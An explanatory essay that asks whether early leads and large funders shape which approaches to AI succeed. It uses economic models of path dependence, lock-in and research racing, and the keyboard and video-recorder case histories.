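# Do path dependence and wealthy funders decide which approaches to AI succeed?

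## The competing approaches, their funders and the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several quite different approaches, or families of methods, such as writing rules for a program to follow or training a network of simple units (a neural network) on data. They have usually worked on several approaches at once, and most of the money has usually gone to one or two of them. Today the companies that train the most capable models nearly all use neural networks, and mostly one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

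The simplest explanation for that outcome is that the winning methods work better. A rival explanation is that an approach that gets ahead early attracts researchers, tools and budgets, which may keep it ahead even where a neglected competitor would have done as well with the same support. Economists have argued since the 1980s over how often this happens to technologies in general and how much anyone loses by it, and most of the terms needed to discuss the AI case come from that argument.

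### The approaches

Symbolic AI programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. A program for medical diagnosis might contain the rule that certain symptoms together point to a certain infection, and a doctor could read the rule and follow each step of the inference. A neural network consists of many simple connected units rather than rules, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit the data. What it learns is stored across millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly.

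Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, credit neural networks with finding patterns and coping with noisy data, and symbolic AI with explanation, formal verification and step-by-step derivations. They count four dominant approaches since 1956: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems (which store expert knowledge in a form a program can reason with), statistical machine learning and, for about the last fifteen years, deep neural networks. The field has replaced its leading approach three times in seventy years, so it has not yet locked itself in permanently. The paper also names six possible next approaches, from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, to neuromorphic hardware, which physically imitates neurons and uses little power. It does not claim that any of the six is likely, and several could include neural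 networks.

The competition within neural networks is narrower and easier to measure. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it, weighting them by their content. This mechanism, called attention, gives the model precise access to anything earlier in the text and suits parallel hardware. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. The memory the model needs while writing also grows with every token.

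The transformer's rivals try to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens. Linear attention and state space models compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but means that the model can no longer look up an individual token. Hybrids combine these methods in one model. Tan and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, classified 58 documented model releases and found no hybrids among the six from 2022 and 2023, nine among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. All eleven of the leading open-weight models they examined (models whose parameters anyone can download) can still look up individual tokens in some way. The sample is hand-picked and doesn't account for market share, but it fits the suggestion in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) that state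 space models may complement the transformer rather than replace it. Because a rival can survive as a component of another model, "winner" and "loser" are only rough labels here.

### The patrons

A patron is a funder large enough to shift what a field works on. AI has had five main kinds.

Defence agencies began funding AI early. Everett, in *A Protean Technology*, dates the AI work of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to 1963, when the program manager J.C.R. Licklider funded Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Civilian grant agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, mostly pay for projects that university researchers propose and other researchers judge. Federal agencies like these supplied the vast majority of US university research funds in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). Controversy over AI's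 social, ethical and philosophical implications also affected both its funding and the aims of many research programmes, according to the National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

Technology companies use their revenue to fund research that they expect to lead to products. The largest also own or rent most of the compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Some of these large companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable and expensive models. Venture investors buy shares in young companies, hoping a few will grow enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. Foundations give money away for a stated purpose and need no financial return, so in principle they can fund work that nobody expects to sell.

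These differences matter because a funder's aims affect which approaches look worth funding. Jensen and colleagues argue that industrial research tends to extend what already works, while government-funded academic research can pursue riskier ideas for decades. Their argument is plausible, but they wrote for a consortium of academic computing researchers that the National Science Foundation supports, and the conclusion favours their own side. The transformer fits their argument poorly because it came from a company's laboratory.

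### Path dependence, increasing returns, lock-in and crowding out

The economic historian Douglas Puffert defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not simply on current conditions. His example is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson carried it over from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have mostly preferred broader track.

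Path dependence has a weaker and a stronger form. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls a process outcome-dependent if the next outcome, or the odds of each possible outcome, depends on the past. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes also depends on the past. A process can be outcome-dependent without being equilibrium-dependent. In Page's example, the settlement of the American West, a gold strike changed which regions filled up first, but people would probably have reached California anyway. By the same reasoning, a funding cut could delay an approach to AI by ten years without changing whether it prevails. The economic historian Paul David, who helped found this literature, uses the stronger form. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines a path-dependent process as one whose long-run probabilities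 evolve with its own history.

Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive the more people adopt or develop it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a case in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) traces a similar loop for deep learning as a whole, in which hardware, larger models, demand and software strengthen one another. The first loop favours particular companies whichever approach they use, while the second favours deep learning itself.

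Lock-in is a state in which an option stays dominant because switching away from it has become too hard. David describes it as a trapping region, which a system leaves only when an outside force or shock changes the situation. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes how a prevalent AI design comes to influence industry standards, teaching and research priorities, all of which a newcomer must then overcome. A locked-in option may be better or worse than its alternatives. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) points out that AI could make existing frameworks in other sciences more productive and therefore harder to abandon. But if a framework is hard to abandon because it works well, it may be the right one to keep.

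Crowding out happens when one approach loses money, people or computing power because another attracts them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example. Among the 3.7 million computer scientists it followed, 54% of all moves between subfields were into AI, while research on systems and theory steadily lost people. The study counts moves into AI from the rest of computer science, so it cannot show whether one approach within AI lost people to another.

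Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Crowding out can cause it without them whenever a budget is fixed. If an agency can afford only one large programme, its first choice excludes the alternatives, even if that choice becomes no more valuable as more people adopt it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that writers on path dependence did not distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. They defined three degrees of path dependence and illustrated each with an imagined version of the contest between the home video formats VHS and Beta.

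Path dependence would be first-degree if VHS and Beta were equally good and VHS won by luck. History would explain the result, but nobody would have lost by it. It would be second-degree if Beta turned out years later to be the better format, but nobody could have known that when buyers were choosing. People might regret the result, but they chose well given what they knew. It would be third-degree if people missed a better result that was within reach. That could happen if most buyers preferred Beta from the start, each unaware that the others did too, and a slim early lead for VHS grew into dominance. It would also be third-degree if everyone could see today that switching would repay its full cost and still nobody switched.

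Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. Let V(a) be the total net benefit to society of an action a, with later benefits discounted to the date of the choice. Suppose people choose a₀ over the available alternatives, and a₀ shapes what they can do afterwards. The path dependence is first-degree if no alternative a₁ has V(a₁) greater than V(a₀). It is second-degree if some alternative does, but nobody knew it at the time. It is third-degree if somebody knew it, or could feasibly have found it out and acted on it, but people chose a₀ anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis call a third-degree outcome remediable, a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson, and they count every cost of the remedy, including gathering information and getting many people to move together.

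Only the third degree of path dependence involves an avoidable mistake. The first involves no loss. The second does, but a sensible person with the knowledge of the day would have made the same decisions, so blaming the funder would mean faulting a lack of foresight that everyone shared. Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare, because anyone who sees a better path can profit by leading others onto it.

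David rejects the scheme. If everyone would gain from a switch after paying all its costs, he argues, rational people would already have switched, so the definition almost guarantees that the category stays empty. He adds that the cost of escaping a bad outcome may itself be a loss that an earlier choice could have avoided. This second objection is weaker than it seems, because Liebowitz and Margolis's definition also covers improvements that were feasible only in the past. But it does show that the test should be applied at the date of the original choice, before switching costs had built up. David also notes that governments can sometimes arrange what private parties cannot, so private parties are not the only ones who might have acted. Puffert objects that the scheme ignores winners and losers. History can affect which company or country ends up with the profits even when society as a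 whole loses nothing.

In AI, the profit argument is weakest on safety. It assumes that the people who would gain from a better path will pay to reach it. A company that builds a more capable model collects the revenue, but a safer model largely benefits people who never buy it. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves list missing markets, people not yet born and failures to coordinate among the reasons their opponents give for doubting the argument.

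### Four claims that need separate evidence

The statement that path dependence and wealthy funders decide which approaches to AI succeed combines four claims, and people often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to support is that history mattered. It requires reason to think that a different order of early events would have led to a different long-run result. Nobody can rerun the history of AI, so the nearest substitute is to compare places or subfields that started differently under similar conditions. For railways, Puffert reports that gauges other than the most common one survive as local standards in regions where neither technology nor traffic favours them. If every region had arrived at the same gauge from different beginnings, merit would be the better explanation.

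It is harder to show that money changed the outcome, because funders give more to approaches that are already succeeding. Funding and success would therefore rise together even if the funding had no effect. Convincing evidence has to come from funding differences unrelated to an approach's promise, such as those caused by a budget cut across all of science or those between grant applications that scored just above and just below the cutoff. Timing is weaker evidence. Jensen and colleagues observe that money, mainly from governments, sustained neural networks and related fields for decades before they succeeded. This shows that the money came first, but not what would have happened without it. There is little direct evidence. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) treats two studies as its closest predecessors. One links funding to more output and impact, the other links AI to larger teams,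 and neither examines whether the source of the money influences what AI researchers choose to study. Even good evidence of influence would not show whether the money helped the better approach or the worse one.

Anyone claiming that a losing approach was better must specify the measure. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Resource use is the compute, energy and money each result requires. Reliability is how rarely the system fails and how predictable its failures are. Safety is how well people can foresee, check and correct its behaviour before it does harm. Rankings can differ between measures. For example, a state space model may use fewer resources than a transformer on a long document but be worse at finding one exact sentence in it.

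A fair comparison would give both approaches similar data, compute and effort. Rankings of finished products do not do this, and Tan and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about designs from them because scores also depend on a model's size and training. Liebowitz and Margolis raise a deeper problem. A technology's merit depends on what people know about it, which depends on where they have already spent money. They think it is impossible to prove or refute the claim that a neglected technology would have excelled with decades of investment. In AI, researchers can partly address this problem by training a neglected design at a larger scale and measuring how well it performs. However, this tests the design only with today's hardware and knowledge, so it does not show how well the design would have performed after decades of work.

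Whether someone could have known and acted depends on whether results, arguments or forecasts available before the choice could have guided a patron with enough money. It also depends on how many other long shots looked just as promising at the time and failed. Jensen and colleagues say that agencies supported neural networks as part of a varied portfolio, not because their success was easy to foresee. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither publication statistics nor peer review reliably identifies the work that will start the next wave.

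Both observations are evidence against the idea that a wise patron could have picked the winner, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a patron could have kept several approaches alive. David recommends this as a general policy where early leads reinforce themselves. He suggests keeping options open for longer than impatient investors would like, and paying for better information before making irreversible commitments. But delay hurts those who would have benefited sooner. A critic of a past funding decision therefore has to show only that a trial affordable at the time had a good enough chance of repaying its cost, not that the neglected approach was certain to succeed.

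## Two ways an early lead can become permanent

Economists have modelled two ways an approach could stay ahead for decades without anyone making a foolish choice. The first is adoption, in which each new user or developer makes a technology more useful to the next, so a small lead grows. The second is racing, in which researchers each pick the line of work with the best chance of a personal reward, and too many pick the same one.

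### Adoption

The standard model of adoption comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out the model, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) made it well known. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each with an old machine that has just worn out, so they cannot wait. Each chooses whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to attract buyers.

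Half the adopters are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. They arrive in random order. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (a_R greater than b_R) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S (b_S greater than a_S) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The terms a and b are the returns from each technology if nobody else had adopted it. The terms r and s are the amounts each earlier adoption adds to those returns, for example because engineers have learned from it. Under increasing returns, r and s are both positive.

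A type R adopter chooses B over A when b_R + r·n_B exceeds a_R + r·n_A. Rearranging gives n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r. Similarly, a type S adopter chooses A over B when n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s. Only the lead matters, not the total number of adopters, and it must exceed the strength of the adopter's original preference divided by the gain per adoption.

Puffert illustrates the model with numbers, in a table he adapted from Arthur's 1989 article. Each type starts with 10 from its favourite and 8 from the other, and each adoption adds 0.1. The critical lead is therefore 2/0.1 = 20. (At exactly 20 the two technologies pay the same, and the calculations below assume that adopters then go with the leader.)

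While A's lead, d, is between −20 and 20, each type R adopter raises it by one and each type S adopter lowers it by one. Because they arrive in random order, d follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on repeated coin tosses. Once d reaches 20, type S adopters also choose A, so A's lead can only grow. At −20, type R adopters likewise switch to B, and B's lead can only grow. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers because the random walk ends when it reaches one.

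From any lead d between the barriers, the next step is equally likely to go up or down, so A's chance of winning at d is the average of its chances at d − 1 and d + 1. The chance therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at −20 to 1 at 20, which makes it (d + 20)/40. From a level start, A wins half the time. If a patron buys A's first ten adoptions, the walk starts at 10 and A wins 30/40, or 75%, of the time. In general, from a level start, A wins with probability s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

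The ten adoptions would be cheap to subsidize. A type S adopter needs a subsidy of slightly more than 2 to choose A when neither technology leads, and about 1.1 once A leads by nine. Even if all ten adopters were type S, the patron would pay roughly 15.5 in total. Rescuing A late would cost far more. If B leads by 120, a type R adopter needs 10 to choose A and a type S adopter needs 14, and the patron has to keep paying for about a hundred adoptions before anyone chooses A without a subsidy. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the outset. He also warned that supporting a technology that has fallen behind is delicate, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the leader.

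### How much luck matters

Luck matters most when R and S adopters are equally common. When one type is more common, the walk drifts towards the technology that type prefers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for this case, which is known from the gambler's ruin problem. If p is the share of adopters who prefer A, k is (1 − p)/p, and the barriers are at plus and minus N, A's chance of winning from a lead of d is (1 − k^(d+N)) / (1 − k^(2N)). The table applies the formula to two values of N.

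| Adopters who prefer A | A wins: barriers at ±2, level start | A wins: barriers at ±20, level start | A wins: barriers at ±20, patron buys B's first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 52% | 54% | 83% | 57% |
| 55% | 60% | 98% | 87% |

A modest majority nearly always wins when the barriers are at ±20, even against a patron who backs the other side, but it wins only 60% of the time when they are at ±2. Wider barriers let more adopters choose freely before the outcome is fixed. When the two types are equally common, the walk lasts 400 adoptions on average with the wide barriers and four with the narrow ones. So increasing returns let small events decide the outcome only if the returns are strong relative to people's preferences or the preferences are almost evenly divided.

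The patron's ten adoptions have no lasting effect on market shares if returns are constant or diminishing. Under constant returns (r and s both zero), R always chooses A and S always chooses B. The lead still varies randomly, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which moves A's share half a percentage point from 50%. Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams fill up. When one technology gets too far ahead, new adopters choose the other, so the barriers push the lead back instead of trapping it.

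### Choosing what is better now

Neither outcome of the contest between R and S is wrong, since each technology suits half the population. Arthur used a variation, in which all adopters are identical, to show that increasing returns can also produce a result that is worse for everyone. A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten adoptions.

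The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. That makes A slightly better for the second adopter, who also takes it, as does everyone after. B would have been worth as much as A after 30 adoptions, and 31 against A's 19 after 90, but it never gets that far because no one is willing to adopt it first. A hundred adopters receive a total of 1,450 from A and would have received 1,750 from B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but that sum covers 110 adopters.) Luck plays no part, because the outcome is the same whatever order the adopters arrive in, and an observer could predict it perfectly.

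People usually mean this version when they suggest that the AI field abandoned a slow starter too soon. It requires the losing approach to start lower but improve faster. If both approaches improved at the same rate, the one that started lower would never catch up, and abandoning it would be right.

### What could stop adoption from locking in

Arthur's adopters look only at the present. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if adopters could see the whole table, those who expected a large market would choose B from the beginning. In one of the two readings of the payoffs they consider, everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, as with a shared standard. Everyone choosing B is then a stable outcome, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. But everyone choosing A is stable too, since a lone adopter of B would receive about 4. So even adopters who can foresee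 the payoffs need some confidence about what others will do, and Arthur found in his 1989 article that rational expectations about others' choices can make lock-in worse.

In the other reading, each adopter's payoff depends only on how many came before. Anyone who knew the table would then want to adopt last, so somebody would have to pay the early adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis think an owner would. Suppose one company owns B and nobody owns A. As long as nobody adopts A, its payoff stays at 10. To match that, the company must pay 6 to each of the first ten adopters of B and 3 to each of the next ten, 90 in all. From the 31st adopter on, B is worth more than 10, and the company can charge for the difference. By the hundredth adopter it could have collected up to 840. If A also had an owner, B's owner would have to spend more to win adopters, but could afford to bid more than A's owner.

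The calculation is a strong reply to Arthur for products with a clear owner, but a weaker one for approaches to AI, because a company can keep a trained model to itself more easily than a family of methods. Google's researchers published the transformer, which now underlies products that compete with Google's own. A sponsor who paid for the early, unrewarding years of an alternative would also risk helping its competitors. Arthur saw that patents are a difficult solution, because latecomers can work around a patent on a specific variant, while a patent on a whole technology stops others from exploring it.

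Puffert notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, limited the model to cases where people have imperfect foresight. AI research fits that condition well, but the condition also weakens the claim that lock-in is an avoidable error, because lock-in that results from ignorance is at most second-degree path dependence.

A further assumption is that returns keep rising. Suppose learning could add at most 1.5 to either technology in the example with two types. Type R would never leave A, because B could reach only 9.5 and A starts at 10. Type S would stay with B for the same reason, and both technologies would survive. Arthur accepted that two technologies can share the market if the gains from experience level off. An approach to AI that has stopped improving with use is therefore more exposed to rivals than one would guess from its market share.

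The model also assumes that experience with A does nothing for B, but in AI it often does, since a better optimiser or a cleaner dataset may help several designs. If a fraction f of the gain from each adoption carries over to the other technology, the advantage per adoption falls from r to r(1 − f). The barriers then move outward, and they disappear if everything carries over. At f = 0.5 the barriers in the example move from 20 to 40, and the patron's ten adoptions raise A's chance to 62.5% instead of 75%. At f = 0.9 the barriers are at 200, and the same ten adoptions raise it to only 52.5%.

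How freely ideas move depends partly on secrecy. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a firm benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it keeps quiet about its dead ends and others repeat them. Secrecy might therefore hold back a neglected approach both by keeping the leaders' successes from its researchers and by leaving them to repeat failures that others have already had.

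### Racing

Racing can make an early lead permanent even without increasing returns. Suppose two research teams can each work on line A, which a single team solves with probability 0.6, or line B, which it solves with probability 0.35. A solution to either is worth 100 and goes to whoever finds it first. If both teams choose A, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so together they expect 84, or 42 each. If they split, they expect 60 + 35 = 95 together. But the team on B would expect only 35, less than the 42 it would expect on A, so both teams choose A.

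By joining line A, the second team adds only 24 to the expected total but expects 42 for itself. The other 18 comes from the first team, whose expectation falls from 60 to 42. Someone directing both teams would send one to B if B's chance of success were above 24%, but a team choosing for itself goes there only if that chance is above 42%.

The crowding has limits. A third team would choose B unprompted, because three teams on A would expect only 31.2 each. Free choice gives the best result with three teams, but with four it puts three on A and one on B, for a total of about 129, when two on each would yield about 142. Racing more often leaves the second line with too few people than with none.

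Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, work out the general case with many researchers and many problems. Researchers move between problems until the expected reward per person is the same everywhere, whereas the best allocation would equalise how much the last researcher to join each problem adds. In the usual model of a patent race, too many researchers therefore work on the problems with the highest returns, and the best allocation can be worth up to about 20% more. This happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. Stronger patents don't help, since the result holds even when inventors collect the full social value of what they invent.

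The losses can be much larger when researchers move on after each discovery. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it must spend resources to start again on another. A good problem left for next year also keeps its value to society, but that doesn't matter to a researcher who expects every good problem to be crowded then too.

Other models change which projects tempt the racing firms. In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms race towards easy projects that are worth less, but sometimes pursue difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) show in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* that the pull of quick projects grows when a field becomes more lucrative, because higher rewards attract more firms, and with more rivals it becomes more important to be first with something. They fitted their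 model to drug development in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic and estimated that a planner would have put 74% more firms on vaccines. Racing accounted for only a small part of that gap. Most of it disappeared when the model let firms earn the full social value of their inventions. So a boom can distort the direction of research, but in the one case with an estimate, the mismatch between profit and public benefit distorted it more than racing did.

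*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) comes closest to describing the fear that today's approach draws effort away from tomorrow's. In its model, a scientist divides working time between a technology that people use now and another that may replace it later. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, while improving the later one earns nothing until people switch, and by then somebody else has probably improved on that work and taken the market. The scientist therefore neglects the later technology, although society would also benefit from the improvements that others build on the scientist's work.

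Suppose that in Acemoglu's two-period example the switch happens with probability 0.5 and others improve on the scientist's work with probability 0.8. Success in the current technology is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 to the scientist, and success in the later one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If each improvement raises quality by 25%, a planner who also counts what others build on the work would value them at 1.6 and 0.6. If the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent, the scientist gives the later technology less than 1% of the time, while the planner would give it about 12%.

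The size of the gap depends on the chosen numbers. Acemoglu uses alternatives to petrol cars as his example, but notes that even several cases in which more variety would have turned out better would not prove that it was the better choice beforehand.

In these models, racing alone doesn't make a lead permanent, because the teams turn to line B once they solve line A. The lead lasts if the popular line keeps producing new problems and work on it improves the odds of solving the next one. Suppose experience raises A's chance to 0.9 while B, which nobody works on, stays at 0.35. Two teams on A now expect 49.5 each, so both are doing better and have more reason to choose A than before. Together they expect 99, but they would expect 125 if they split, so the waste has grown from 11 to 26.

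### When several approaches are worth keeping

The racing example doesn't apply directly to symbolic AI and neural networks, or to transformers and their rivals. In that example, A and B are different problems, and solving both is worth 200. Competing approaches to AI are often different ways of reaching the same goal, a case that Hopenhayn and Squintani expressly leave out. If there is only one prize of 100, putting both teams on A is the better choice, because it succeeds with probability 0.84, while splitting them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.74.

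That conclusion assumes that the two teams on A succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the approach itself either works or doesn't, so both teams succeed or both fail. The probability of success is then 0.6 if both teams work on A and 0.74 if they split between A and B. Yet both teams still choose A, because each expects 30 there and a team that moved to B would expect 24.5. The case for pursuing several approaches to the same goal therefore depends on whether groups using the leading approach would fail together. Ten labs that train similar models on similar data may amount to fewer than ten independent attempts.

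Increasing returns make it more wasteful to keep several technologies in use. In Arthur's example with identical adopters, sending 50 people to each technology yields a total payoff of 1,100, less than either would yield with all hundred, so permanent equal funding would be the worst of the three policies. A limited trial looks much better. Suppose the first ten adopters try B and everyone then knows how fast it improves. If B turns out to be a dud and the rest return to A, the total is 150 lower than if everyone had chosen A, because those ten received less and A fell ten adoptions behind. If B improves as in the table, everyone stays with it and the total is 300 higher than with A. The trial is therefore worth making if B's chance of being that good is above one in three. With a thousand adopters and the same steady improvement, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Real returns rarely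 rise steadily for that long, but in general, the more people will use the eventual winner, the lower the chance of success needed to justify a trial.

An early lead can also become permanent when people learn too little about the alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows how good either technology is. Each use improves a technology and reduces uncertainty about it, so a run of early trials with one option can decide which technology wins before anyone has learned much about the other. A private adopter bears the cost of a trial but shares the knowledge gained, whereas a planner would count that knowledge as part of the return. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this failure could, in principle, be corrected.

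The proposed remedies rely on different people. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for the less profitable or less feasible lines, paid for by the state, private consortia or donors. That would give foundations and grant agencies a role that companies in the race cannot easily fill. Bryan and Lemus are less hopeful about broad rewards, because good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Acemoglu points to researchers who prefer an unfashionable subject or believe in it more than others do. Their stubbornness partly makes up for the market's lack of variety, but only while someone pays their salaries.

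Arthur raised the objection that being stuck with an inferior technology is costly, but so is exploring many unknown ones, and a government may not be able to tell which will eventually prove worthwhile. A funder with a fixed budget should want small, early, informative trials and be willing to stop them.

### What the models would measure in AI

In AI, an adopter could be a lab choosing the design of its next model or a student choosing a thesis topic. The number r would be how much each earlier project with an approach improves the results of the next one at the same cost, through better software, chips designed for the approach, published training methods and more people who know how to use them. The difference a_R − b_R would be how much better one approach suits a lab's own task, apart from any benefit from earlier projects.

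The barrier is the gain a user would get from the alternative, divided by the amount each adoption adds to the leader's advantage. In an invented example, a lab working on very long documents would gain 10% from an alternative to the transformer, and each transformer project adds a tenth of a percentage point to the transformer's advantage. The lab gives up on the alternative when the transformer is 100 projects ahead. Estimating the real figures would require comparing designs at equal cost as their use spread, and separating what experience added from what each design could always do. Arthur left it to later work to show whether his results hold in any part of the actual economy.

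Two of the model's simplifications are especially important here. Arthur's adopters are all the same size, while a frontier lab's decision may bring more engineers, code and custom hardware than hundreds of academic projects. One large patron could therefore carry an approach from a level start to the barrier in a single step, without the long random walk in which other adopters' preferences could affect the outcome. On the other hand, Arthur's adopters choose only once, whereas a lab chooses again with every new AI model and can test a rival design at small scale or build it into a hybrid.

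A third technology with no users can still overcome these barriers and win the next adopter if its starting payoff exceeds the leader's current one. To do so, it must make up for the benefit the leader gets from past adoptions, which is r multiplied by their number. Each new project the leader attracts adds to that benefit and makes entry harder.

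## What keyboards, video recorders, reactors and cars show

Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win, but not that this has ever happened. Economists have argued about whether it has, mostly using the examples of typewriter keyboards, video recorders, nuclear reactors and cars. Each case raises the questions of where the early lead came from, who paid for it, whether the losing technology was better, and whether anyone could have known that and switched in time.

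### Keyboards

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and the bars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes first arranged the letters alphabetically, then rearranged them by trial and error to reduce the jams. In 1873, James Densmore, a promoter who backed the venture, arranged for the arms maker Remington to manufacture the machine.

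QWERTY typewriters sold slowly, and the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers then found mechanisms that had no typebars to jam. Some of these makers used a layout called Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of non-typebar machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

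David attributed the success of Remington's keyboard to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to that layout. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive and rearranging a machine had become cheap, so other manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardize too early on "the wrong system".

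To show that it was wrong, he relied on a later layout, which August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that the Navy's result deserves little trust because Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, conducted the 1944 study himself and stood to earn licence fees if the government adopted his layout. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, published its own test of 20 typists. Those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and the study advised against switching. The sample was small, but the government was a buyer large enough to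 change the standard.

Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for Sholes's machine. Jams were most likely between bars that hung next to each other, so a good layout would give neighbouring bars to letters that rarely occur together. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, consecutive letters fall on neighbouring bars 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that the layout was deliberate, but it doesn't explain why people kept using QWERTY after other designs began to replace the jam-prone one in about 1900.

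Their case is weaker for the later period. They find that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands on most of the very common letter combinations, but they check only ten pairs and five triples, and they cite a model of finger movement that puts Dvorak slightly ahead. They also point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software, but hardly anyone does. People who switch no longer have to buy a new machine, but they still have to relearn to type, so this shows only that most people expect the gain to be too small to justify the effort.

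The dispute has mostly overlooked the choice buyers had. In 1895 nobody could buy Dvorak's layout. The alternative to QWERTY was Ideal, and a test of Dvorak doesn't show how good Ideal was. The case does support the weaker claim that history mattered. French typists still use a variant called AZERTY, and German typists use one called QWERTZ. Differences between the languages may justify some of this, but like the leftover railway gauges, the variants look more like inheritance than the result of each country finding its best layout.

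### Video recorders

Betamax lost to VHS despite having an early lead. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The actual contest was unlike any of the imagined versions that Liebowitz and Margolis used to define their three degrees of path dependence.

VHS came from JVC, a subsidiary of the electronics company Matsushita. Sony had shown both companies the details of Betamax, hoping to agree on a common standard, and the two machines were technically very similar. The main difference was the cassette. Sony chose one the size of a paperback, which held an hour of recording, while JVC chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for a film. Running the tape more slowly gives a longer recording but a worse picture. Because its cassette held more tape, VHS could always offer a better combination of recording time and picture quality.

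RCA, an American television maker, wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and within six weeks Matsushita had a VHS machine that ran for four hours. RCA began selling it in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996. VHS was still outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one in mid-1979. By 1983 Betamax's world share had fallen to 12%.

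Of four picture-quality comparisons in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference, though many people remember Betamax as having the better picture. Buyers cared about playing time, and VHS was ahead on that throughout. Money doesn't explain why VHS won, because both camps had large companies behind them and matched each other's price cuts.

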